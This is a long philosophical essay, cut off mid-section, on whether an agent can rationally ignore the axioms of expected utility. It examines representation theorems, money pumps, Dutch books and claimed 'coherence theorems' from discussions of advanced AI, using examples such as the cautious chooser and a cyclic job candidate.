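# Can an Agent Rationally Ignore the Axioms of Expected Utility?

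## Expected utility, its axioms, and the reply "so what?"

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. Economists often use the theory to describe or predict behaviour, but people depart from it in many everyday situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, these departures leave open whether people *should* choose by expected utility, which is the question philosophers argue about. A common argument that they should starts from a few conditions on preferences, the axioms of the theory, and holds that anyone who breaks one of them is irrational, but an agent who breaks one may reply "so what?".

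### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a walk without an umbrella. A sure outcome is a lottery with only one possible outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, requires the description of an outcome to include everything the agent cares about. Otherwise, an agent who cares about something missing from the description can look confused when she is not.

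The Encyclopedia's example is a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She would most like to end up dry with her hands free (utility 10). Dry but burdened with an umbrella is worse (5), and wet is worst (0). The two options come out as follows:

- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take it.

Bentham and Mill thought of utility as pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today mostly treat it as a measure of preference, so an outcome has a higher utility for an agent simply because she prefers it. She need not be selfish, since a parent may prefer her own death to her child's. Utility is also different from money. In 1738 Bernoulli pointed out that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a half chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so.

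Ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine which choice expected utility theory recommends. Suppose another walker ranks the three outcomes the same way, but with utilities of 8, 4 and 2. For her, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The two walkers differ in the gambles they would accept. The first, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, puts carrying the umbrella halfway between the worst and best outcomes, so she is indifferent between carrying it and a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the best outcome and a 1/2 chance of the worst. The second is indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is 1/3. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, which is less than the first walker requires and more than the second does.

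The zero point and the unit, however, are arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every comparison of expected utilities unchanged. We can therefore set the utility of any single outcome to 0.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The umbrella example began with utilities and derived preferences from them. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern began instead with preferences over lotteries and worked out the conditions under which some utilities fit them. These conditions are now usually stated as four axioms. Below, X, Y and Z are any lotteries, and a mix of X and Z is a lottery that yields X with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, and Z otherwise. The examples are Gustafsson's.

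- **Completeness.** For any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. *Violation:* someone cannot compare an apple with an orange, so that she neither prefers one of them nor is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z. *Violation:* a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent within each pair, but she can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three.
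- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, then she prefers a mix of X and Z to a mix of Y and Z in the same proportions. *Violation:* someone prefers a safe prize to a gamble on a bigger one, but switches once the same extra chance of getting nothing dilutes both.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some mix of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mix of X and Z. *Violation:* someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar.

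A person who prefers neither the apple nor the orange need not be indifferent between them. We can test for indifference by slightly improving one option and seeing whether she then prefers it. In Thornley's essay *there are no coherence theorems*, an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, and if a dollar is added to either pot, she prefers that one. She also has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may well leave her just as undecided. Philosophers call this second attitude a preferential gap, and Completeness rules it out.

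The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem runs as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms *if and only if* there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries X and Y

the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X and each sum runs over all the outcomes. An agent with such a function is *representable* as an expected-utility maximizer. She need not do any sums, or have heard of utility. Her preferences only have to match the ranking that the sums would give.

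The "if" half, from the function to the axioms, is easier to see. Numbers are always comparable and their order is transitive, so any ranking by numbers is complete and transitive. The expected utility of a mix is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so mixing the same share of Z into X and into Y cannot reverse their order. If Y ranks between Z and X, then as the share of X in a mix of X and Z grows from zero to one, the mix's expected utility rises continuously from Z's to X's and passes Y's, as Continuity requires.

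The proof of the "only if" half, which goes from the axioms to the utility function, constructs the utilities as the umbrella example suggests. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For each outcome in between, consider gambles that yield either the best outcome or the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best at which the agent finds the gamble exactly as good as the outcome, and the axioms guarantee that there is such a chance. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a larger lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces every lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

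The four axioms cover lotteries with finitely many outcomes; a more general version needs a further condition. The proof also assumes that a lottery over lotteries is the same thing as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, lists this assumption as a fifth axiom, called Reduction, whereas Gustafsson counts it as part of the background algebra.

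### The cautious chooser

Consider an agent with these two preferences:

- She prefers $1M for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3M (and nothing otherwise).
- She prefers a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M (again with nothing otherwise).

We can call her the cautious chooser. Gustafsson uses her preferences to introduce Independence, and simplified them from a 1979 example by Kahneman and Tversky, which was itself a variation on a famous problem of the economist Maurice Allais. She explains that she does not want to risk getting nothing when she could take the sure million, but that if she might get nothing whatever she picks, she would rather try for the larger prize.

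No utility function fits her. Set u(0) = 0, as one always may. Then her preference for the sure million requires

u(1M) > ½ · u(3M),

and her preference for the 1/3 chance of $3M requires

⅓ · u(3M) > ⅔ · u(1M).

With u(0) = 0, multiplying both sides of ⅓ · u(3M) > ⅔ · u(1M) by 3/2 gives ½ · u(3M) > u(1M), which contradicts u(1M) > ½ · u(3M). The contradiction holds for any value of u(0), since u(1M) would have to be both above and below the midpoint of u(0) and u(3M).

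She violates the Independence axiom. Let X be $1M for certain, Y a 1/2 chance of $3M, and Z nothing. A mix that gives her X with probability 2/3 and Z otherwise is a 2/3 chance of $1M. Replacing X with Y in that mix gives her a 1/3 chance of $3M, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. She prefers X to Y, so Independence requires her to prefer the first mix, but she prefers the second.

No utility curve accounts for both of her preferences. She may find the second and third million each less valuable than the one before, and by itself this would explain why she takes the sure million. If u(1M) is 1 and u(3M) is 1.5, for instance, the sure million beats the gamble by 1 to 0.75. But with the same utilities, the 2/3 chance of $1M beats the 1/3 chance of $3M by about 0.67 to 0.5, and she prefers the 1/3 chance.

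The proof assumes that "nothing" is the same outcome in all the gambles. If ending up with nothing feels worse to her when she could have had a certain million, she cares about that difference, so it belongs in the description of the outcome, and the contradiction no longer follows. Suppose instead that ending up with nothing feels the same to her either way, and that she cares about the money and how the chances are spread over it.

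### Sure losses: dominated strategies, money pumps and Dutch books

One criticism of an agent who breaks the axioms is that no utility function fits her preferences. The other common criticism is that she can face a sure loss, and people often confuse three terms for this.

A *dominated strategy* is a plan for which some available alternative does better in at least one possible state of the world and worse in none. An agent who follows it gives up a chance to do better that carried no risk of doing worse.

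A *money pump* is a decision problem, known to the agent in advance, in which her preferences lead her to pay for what she could have kept for free. In the simplest kind, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a little for each swap until she holds A again. The money is incidental; as Schwarz stresses, the problem is that her preferences lead her to a dominated strategy. She ends up with what Gustafsson calls a *souring* of the option she could have kept, a version that is certainly worse in one respect she cares about and otherwise the same. She must know the whole set-up beforehand because losing to someone who knows more than she does need not be a sign of irrationality.

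A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it will not. She finds it fair to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it does not. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. Betting odds that violate the axioms of probability always allow a Dutch book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that odds which obey the axioms do not allow one if the bets are suitably restricted.

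The axioms in that result are the axioms of *probability*, which govern degrees of belief. In the rain example, the agent's two confidences add up to 120% when they should add up to 100%, and she can fix the mistake by changing them. Her desires and her attitude to risk are irrelevant. The cautious chooser's degrees of belief already satisfy the axioms: she treats a 1/3 chance as a 1/3 chance, and the remaining 2/3 as her chance of getting nothing. So a Dutch book argument, in the strict sense, gives her no reason to revise either of her preferences. Thornley makes the same complaint against writers who cite Dutch books in support of expected utility maximization. An argument that her preferences make her exploitable has to use a money pump.

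### The argument, and three places to say "so what?"

Put together, the case against someone like the cautious chooser looks like this:

1. Whoever violates one of the four axioms (a) is not representable as an expected-utility maximizer, and (b) would in some possible situation knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free.
2. Anyone of whom (a) or (b) is true is irrational.
3. Anyone who is irrational has a reason to change.
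4. So whoever violates one of the axioms has a reason to change her preferences until they satisfy it.

Of the two claims in premise 1, only non-representability follows from the theorem. Exploitability (b) does not, because the theorem contains nothing about trades, losses or dominated strategies. As Thornley insists, people who argue for (b) need substantive assumptions about how the agent handles a sequence of choices, and those might be false. Gustafsson thinks that money pumps support Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but for Continuity he claims only an argument that is almost a money pump. An agent may therefore deny that anyone could pump her at all. She would then be disputing the premise rather than asking "so what?", but if she is right, the only remaining objection is that she is not representable.

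Someone who replies "so what?" accepts a fact but denies that anything follows from it. For example, the cautious chooser can accept the proof above that she has no utility function and ask why that makes her irrational. On the modern reading, utility is only a way of recording preferences, so there is no quantity she is failing to obtain, as there might be if utility were pleasure or some other good. Her critic has to show that rationality requires obeying the axioms, and the theorem does not show this. Schwarz says explicitly that this step is missing and sees nothing incoherent in a desire for predictability. Others would say that expected utility maximization is the foundation of means-end reasoning and needs no further support, but that will not persuade someone who has just rejected it.

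She can also say "so what?" about exploitability. Even if a money pump for her preferences is possible, it requires an exploiter who knows exactly what to offer and in what order, and she may never meet such a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books raises a parallel worry about bets: if an agent thinks it unlikely that she will face a clever bookie, or expects simply to refuse the bets, it is hard to see why a merely potential loss should matter. Gustafsson's answer rests on two principles. The first is that knowingly paying for what you could have kept for free is irrational. The second is that there is no luck in rationality, so if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences into irrationality, those preferences are irrational everywhere, however rare the situation. But Gustafsson says outright that his argument against cyclic preferences does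 not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects, or that it is useful to be without them, so it does not show the agent that she will lose anything.

Finally, the agent can question premise 3. She concedes that her preferences do not fit together as rational preferences should, and that she is irrational by that standard, but asks why she should care about the standard. Philosophers distinguish *structural* rationality, which concerns whether one's attitudes fit together, from responding correctly to the reasons one has. The axioms, if they are requirements of rationality at all, are requirements of structural rationality, and it is not obvious that a lack of fit among attitudes is itself a reason to do anything about them.

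"Is it irrational?" and "why should the agent care?" are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the other. The literature on Dutch books has examples in both directions. In one, a person has no idea whether a complicated sentence is true, though it is in fact a logical truth. The probability axioms, on a common formulation, require full confidence in it, but a confidence of one half seems more reasonable given how little she knows. If she is forced to post odds on the sentence against a bookie who will exploit any opening, and she knows that it is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, she may do better to post 1 or 0. Any number in between guarantees a loss, even though there was nothing wrong with her half-confidence. In the opposite case, someone offers a prize for having degrees of belief that violate the axioms. Even if violating them is irrational, the prize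 is a reason to do it.

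## What follows from being representable as an expected-utility maximizer

If nobody can exploit the cautious chooser, the only complaint against her is that no utility function fits her preferences. Whether this matters depends on what an agent gains from having preferences that fit one. A representation theorem might show that such an agent has an orderly mind, or that she is acting as she ought to. Other theorems might connect representability with avoiding losses.

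### From preferences to a mind

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts from lotteries with known probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for choices without given probabilities, such as whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. As Buchak explains in *Decision Theory*, if an agent's preferences among such acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability function might be read as her beliefs and the utility function as her desires.

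Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against two ways philosophers have used representation theorems. The psychological use is meant to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. The normative use is meant to justify the rules that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms and that people should maximize expected utility.

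Both uses need a step from "can be represented as" to "is" that the theorems do not supply. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, so his preferences satisfy the axioms. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler endangered and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe and acts on it. Since his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these no longer describe what he believes or wants, and he no longer maximizes expected utility.

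Ruling out this kind of mismatch between an agent's preferences and its beliefs and desires, however implausible it may seem, requires a further assumption about how the three are connected. Meacham and Weisberg ask where that assumption could come from.

We could read the theorem as an empirical claim that its probabilities and utilities describe people's beliefs and desires. The evidence is against this. Some people drive three miles further for petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper, and spend more on the extra fuel than they save. Many would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could defend the claim by crediting these people with a passion for bargains, but if we do this for every impulse and habit, "utility" just means whatever is left of a preference after we factor out belief. We could claim instead that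 the theorem describes people approximately, but rival theories predict their choices better. Or we could claim only that the numbers *would* describe people if their preferences satisfied the axioms. No evidence supports or contradicts this, because psychologists have never studied such people. An agent could also have such preferences in many ways, including without numerical beliefs.

The other possibility is to make the connection true by defining "utility" as the number the theorem assigns. Then anyone whose preferences break the axioms has no utilities, which seems to include nearly everyone. Anyone who does have utilities automatically maximizes their expected value, so the advice to maximize expected utility can't help anyone.

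The normative use fails for much the same reason. The usual argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that anyone whose preferences do so is representable as an expected-utility maximizer, and that we therefore ought to *be* expected-utility maximizers. This is invalid as stated. Meacham and Weisberg describe a man called Jones, for whom drinking a glass of old malt whisky has the highest expected utility, but who pours it down the sink. If his preferences as a whole match those of some possible puritan, he is representable as an expected-utility maximizer and has done everything the premises require, even though he has not maximized his own expected utility. To make the argument valid, we would need to assume that whenever a representation exists, its functions are the agent's real beliefs and desires. That is the psychological claim restricted to agents who satisfy the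 axioms, and it is still either unsupported or true by definition.

A defender might draw only the weaker conclusion that we ought to act *as if* we were maximizing expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this conclusion only restates a premise. To act this way is just to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, and the argument already assumed that we ought to have such preferences.

I think this is the important reply for the cautious chooser, because her critic needs the weaker conclusion. Buchak clarifies the difficulty by distinguishing two readings of "maximize expected utility". The first is "given your utility function, maximize its expectation". If utilities only record preferences, the cautious chooser has no utility function, so this reading cannot apply to her. The second is "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". This applies to her,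 but it is equivalent to the axioms, so it cannot be a reason for accepting them.

### Two attempts to repair the argument

Christensen and Zynda have each tried to defend the normative use without assuming that the representation describes the agent's mind. Both defenses concern degrees of belief, so even if they succeeded completely, they would not address the cautious chooser's attitude to risk.

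According to Meacham and Weisberg, Christensen replaces the psychological assumption with the norm that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. Holmes's state of mind is then possible but irrational. Christensen adds that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that only one probability function fits preferences that do. He concludes that our degrees of belief ought to be probabilities.

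The trouble is that many functions that are not probability functions fit the same preferences. Meacham and Weisberg give the example

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, for any p below 1.

This turns a probability of 1/4 into −2/3, 1/2 into 0, and 3/4 into 2. The order stays the same, so an agent with these degrees of belief still prefers to stake the prize on whatever she is more confident of, as Christensen's norm requires. But her degrees of belief violate the probability axioms. If two mutually exclusive outcomes each have probability 1/4, the probability that one of them happens is 1/2. Her degree of belief that one of them happens is therefore 0, but her degrees of belief in the separate outcomes add up to −4/3.

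Zynda answers that p and f(p) are two notations for one state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. On his view, the only real facts about an agent's beliefs are those that every fitting function shares, namely which propositions she finds more likely than others. The numbers are not real, so she cannot be obliged to make them add up, though she can still be obliged to order propositions sensibly. For example, if she finds A more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, she should find "A or C" more likely than "B or C".

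Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves too little of belief. On Zynda's view, nobody ever thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, and nobody is more confident of something than somebody else is. But these differences seem to explain why some choices are easier than others. You would immediately stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien.

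One could also combine the two proposals and argue only for the sensible ordering. This avoids the problem of the odd functions, but the conclusion is more plausible than the premises. Anyone who doubts the rule about "A or C" is unlikely to accept it because of preference axioms that are harder to believe.

### Starting from dominance

Easwaran justifies expected utility theory differently in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. He takes probabilities and utilities as given and starts from dominance, which almost nobody questions. He then extends the ranking by adding conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between two acts. The resulting ranking agrees with expected utility theory wherever that theory gives an answer, and it also covers some cases where expected utilities are infinite or undefined.

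An indifference condition can let dominance rank options that it otherwise couldn't. Suppose a gamble gives a utility of 9 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while the alternative gives 5 either way. Neither option dominates the other. Now suppose that moving utility between equally likely states makes no difference to how good an option is. The gamble is then as good as getting 4.5 either way, and getting 5 either way dominates that.

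This approach avoids the problem about Holmes because it never infers his beliefs and desires from his preferences. It also lets a critic say that the cautious chooser has utilities and is failing to maximize their expected value, a criticism that a representation theorem cannot support. But she would dispute the condition about moving utility between states, because she cares about how good and bad results are spread over the possibilities. Easwaran says that his theory needs assumptions about as strong as the classical ones.

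The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, seems to assume less. It directly connects avoiding dominated strategies with being representable as an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose a farmer values each apple at one unit of utility and carrots at nothing. She sees an empty field, which would look the same in either of two worlds. In the ordinary world, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields only carrots. In the odd world, planting apples yields only carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. She can also flip a coin to decide which to plant.

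| Policy | Expected apples, ordinary world | Expected apples, odd world |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin between them | 5 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing is dominated by the coin toss, among other policies, but the coin toss is undominated. Each policy can be plotted as a point (x, y), where x is apples in the ordinary world and y is apples in the odd world. By changing the odds of the toss, the farmer can reach any point on the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 5), where x + 2y = 10. Every available policy lies on or below this line, but any policy that did better than the coin toss in one world and no worse in the other would lie above it.

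The line also gives us probabilities. Dividing by 3 turns x + 2y ≤ 10 into

⅓x + ⅔y ≤ 10/3.

The left-hand side is the expected number of apples for someone who assigns probability 1/3 to the ordinary world and 2/3 to the odd world. Under those probabilities, the coin toss has an expected value of 10/3, and no policy does better. The farmer who tosses the coin can therefore be represented as an expected-utility maximizer with those beliefs.

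The theorem generalizes this. With finitely many worlds, observations and actions, a policy is undominated *if and only if* it maximizes expected utility for some probability function that gives every world a positive probability. Such a policy must be undominated, because a dominating policy would do better in some world and worse in none, and so would have a higher expected utility. For the converse, each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in each world. Randomizing between policies gives all the points between them, so the available points form a convex set. If a policy is undominated, a flat boundary separates this set from the points that would improve on that policy, and the slope of the boundary gives the probabilities.

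This theorem links dominance with representability, but it is of limited use against someone who says "so what?", because it assumes the attitude to risk that the cautious chooser lacks. It starts from an agent who already has a utility function, and even the 5 and 2.5 in the table are *expected* apples. If the farmer did not already value an even chance of ten apples at half the value of ten apples, the coin toss would not belong at that point.

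It also doesn't require the farmer to use her own probabilities. Suppose she is 99% sure she is in the ordinary world. Planting apples then has an expected value of 9.9, and planting carrots 0.05. Planting carrots is still undominated, because nothing else does as well in the odd world. It would maximize expected utility for someone who thought the odd world at least twice as likely as the ordinary one, but the farmer doesn't think that, so she is in the same position as Jones with his whisky.

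An agent who behaves absurdly can also be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. If we add a third world in which planting yields nothing but burning down the barn makes a thousand apples appear, burning down the barn becomes undominated. Giving that world a probability of just 1% is enough to represent the arsonist as maximizing expected utility, because burning down the barn then yields 10 apples in expectation and planting yields at most 9.9. If we allow enough strange worlds, we can represent almost any act this way.

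### Is there a theorem that says more?

In online discussions of advanced AI, people often cite a family of "coherence theorems" as showing that agents must maximize expected utility or else do worse than they could. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the general idea that an agent must be following dominated strategies if we cannot view its behaviour as fitting some consistent overall ordering of preferences.

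Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite and found none with the conclusion that an agent who is not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. His essay, *there are no coherence theorems*, covers the following results:

- Savage's theorem and a similar one by Bolker and Jeffrey, like the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, only connect axioms with representability.
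- Dutch book theorems constrain only degrees of belief.
- Cox's theorem derives something equivalent to probabilities from conditions on how plausibility should work. It contains neither preferences nor losses.
- The complete class theorem mentions dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked Completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options.

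Some readers objected to the title. One called it plainly wrong because the theorems exist and concern coherence in an ordinary sense of the word. By Thornley's standard, the commenter added, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because someone might reject the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley replied that his definition follows common usage, but that the label does not matter because none of the theorems has the conclusion people attribute to them.

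Another critic produced a small theorem of the disputed kind. Suppose that for any two situations there is an amount the agent would pay to move from one to the other, where a negative amount means she would have to be paid. If she would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, and would then go from C back to A for free, she is open to the simplest kind of money pump. To avoid this, she must demand payment for the last move. Thornley accepts this result but notes how little it covers. It rules out cyclic preferences, which is much less than the four axioms require, and it assumes that the agent can compare any two situations, since she has a price for every move.

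By the end of the exchange, Thornley and the critic agreed on nearly all the mathematics. The critic thought it fair to leave out an assumption when describing a theorem in plain English, but Thornley thought this one was too important to omit. Thornley is clearly right that the assumption matters for an agent who violates Completeness, because a theorem that assumes complete preferences cannot show that she will lose anything by lacking them. Thornley also describes a policy by which she might avoid losses.

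### Redescribing the outcomes

Representability seems to bring the agent too little. It may also be too easy to achieve, because every agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer if the outcomes are described in enough detail.

The cautious chooser can be an example. No utility function fits her if "nothing" is the same outcome in every gamble. But suppose we count "nothing, after turning down a sure million" as a separate outcome, and use these utilities:

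- $3M: 2.4
- $1M: 1
- nothing: 0
- nothing, after turning down a sure million: −1

Both of her preferences now maximize expected utility. The sure million has an expected utility of 1, against 0.7 for the even chance of $3M, and the 1/3 chance of $3M has 0.8, against about 0.67 for the 2/3 chance of $1M. The arithmetic is the same whether or not she minds how she came to have nothing, and in the original story she did not mind.

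We can do the same for a sequence of choices. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, develops Rohin Shah's reply to the claim that sufficiently optimized AI systems will look coherent. Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Her preferences look circular if the outcomes are places, but if the outcomes are whole histories of the world, she may simply like travelling in a circle. For any series of choices, some utility function gives the highest value to exactly those histories in which the agent makes them, so no behaviour could then show that her preferences are incoherent.

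Ngo thinks that an obvious response, insisting that outcomes are states of the world at a moment, excludes sensible aims. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single moment that contains the evidence of whether she succeeded. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest.

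Even if we consider only momentary states, the traveller's behaviour need not be incoherent. When she returns to San Francisco she is a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking she is in a new state. We usually ignore such details, but Ngo points out that the axioms allow an agent to care about them enormously. He later lost confidence in the particular definitions of coherence he had used, though not in the general argument.

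The axioms constrain preferences only if we limit which outcomes count as different. The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If there is no good reason to care about a memory of the journey, that memory does not by itself make the outcome different. The traveller then returns to the same outcome with $150 less, and the traveller's preferences are still circular.

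The drawback of Broome's proposal is that we can no longer apply the axioms without first deciding what it is rational to care about. Whether the cautious chooser violates Independence now depends on whether it is rational for her to mind having given up a sure million. If it is, getting nothing after giving up the million is a different outcome from merely getting nothing, and she has not violated the axiom. Her critic therefore has to show that such regret is irrational before he can use the axiom against her. The axioms were supposed to be attractive because they let people care about whatever they like and only required their preferences to fit together.

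Gustafsson's requirement that an outcome include everything the agent cares about is less demanding, because it depends on what she does care about, not on what she should care about. But we cannot tell from the cautious chooser's choices alone whether she feels the regret.

### A theorem about the final state

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) limits the outcomes in another way, by letting an agent intrinsically value only the state of the world at one fixed future time. At each step, the agent sees the complete state of the world and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the next state.

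Suppose our traveller has several days, can travel for free to any of the three cities each day, and always stays where she is. If staying is optimal when she starts in San Francisco, then neither San Jose nor Berkeley can be a better place to end up. If staying is also optimal when she starts in San Jose, then San Francisco cannot be better than San Jose. The same holds for Berkeley. So her policy can be optimal only if all three cities are equally good, in which case it does not matter what she does.

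The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t + 1],

where S′ ranges over the states she can reach in the next step. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value. Now suppose that the agent could go to either A or B from two different places, and that she goes to A from one and to B from the other. The first choice requires A to be at least as good as B, and the second requires B to be at least as good as A, so they must be equally good. It follows that the final states to which A and B eventually lead her are equally good too. If enough of these equalities link up to include every final state, the policy is optimal only for someone who does not care how things end. If they do not, we can find a way of valuing the final states, with some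 better than others, that makes the policy optimal.

This answers the claim that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Wentworth and Lorell agree that the claim is true if we may assign value to intermediate steps, since we can then reward whatever the agent does. But they think it misses the point, because coherence is about pursuing some *specific* kind of thing, particularly results far in the future. Their theorem also does not require trades or exploiters, and they expect a version of it to hold for agents who are only approximately optimal.

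However, the theorem depends heavily on the restriction to final states. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post imagines someone who picks prize room A when she comes in by the front door and prize room B when she comes in by the side door. Her choices are inconsistent if the final state is only the room she is in. If the final state also records which door she used, there are four final states instead of two, and her choices are consistent. More generally, if every state contains its own history, no two paths lead to the same state and the theorem excludes nothing. Wentworth, answering a closely related objection, conceded the technical point but stressed that the agent in the theorem must observe the entire state, and real agents cannot observe every microscopic trace of the past.

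Another commenter complained that the theorem assumes values for the final states, when proving that such values exist is most of what a coherence theorem should do. This matters for agents with preferential gaps. In this framework, if someone takes the Fabergé egg on one occasion and the wedding album on another, her policy is optimal only if she values them equally. But she may have no preference between them *without* valuing them equally, in which case the framework misdescribes her. The theorem is also presented as a toy, chiefly because it leaves out uncertainty, so it does not apply to the cautious chooser's preferences between gambles.

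## How money pumps work and what a sure loss proves

Almost none of the theorems above shows that an agent who violates the axioms would lose anything. To show that, a critic has to describe a sequence of choices in which the agent's own preferences lead her to a loss. The oldest example, from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, concerns cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Few philosophers want to defend such preferences, so if a sure loss proves anything about rationality, it should do so in this case.

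### Three contracts

In Gustafsson's version of the story, a candidate for a university post can hold one of three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. The dean has already given her A. He hints that he could let her have C instead for $20, and she pays. She then pays $20 to trade C for B, and another $20 to trade B for A. She now has the contract she started with and has lost $60, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

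Whether this happens to her depends on how she approaches a series of choices. The literature distinguishes four ways:

- *Myopic choice*: she treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make.
- *Naive choice*: she looks at all the plans open to her, picks one with an acceptable outcome and sets out on it, without asking whether she will later abandon it.
- *Sophisticated choice*: she predicts what she would choose later and takes those predictions into account now.
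- *Resolute choice*: she adopts the best overall plan and carries it out, even where her preference at the time would favour leaving it.

The myopic candidate loses her $60 because she considers each swap on its own and prefers what it gets her. The naive candidate can lose it too, even if she rules out from the start any plan that ends with A and $60 less. She might plan to make two swaps and finish with B, since that plan is as good as any when her preferences are circular. But once she holds B, she can no longer have A for free. She can only keep B or pay another $20 for A, and she prefers to pay.

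The sophisticated candidate escapes, provided she knows about all three offers beforehand. She uses *backward induction*, which means working out her last choice first:

- **Third offer, B for A.** She would accept, because she prefers A to B by more than $20.
- **Second offer, C for B.** Accepting would lead on to A with $60 gone. Refusing leaves her with C and $20 gone, which she prefers, so she would refuse.
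- **First offer, A for C.** Accepting now leads to C with $20 gone, and refusing leaves her with A. She prefers C, so she accepts.

She pays one bribe, becomes an assistant professor and stops. She prefers her new contract to the old one even after the bribe, so she has not paid for something she could have kept for free. The same reasoning protects her in longer pumps of this kind. She knows before the first trade where it would lead, and she makes it only if she prefers that outcome to what she holds.

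A loss counts against an agent's preferences only if she knows the whole set-up in advance. Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that such foresight would stop the pump, so the money-pump argument seemed to fail. According to his *Money Pump with Foresight*, most philosophers had come to reject the claim that cyclic preferences make an agent exploitable.

### A pump that works despite foresight

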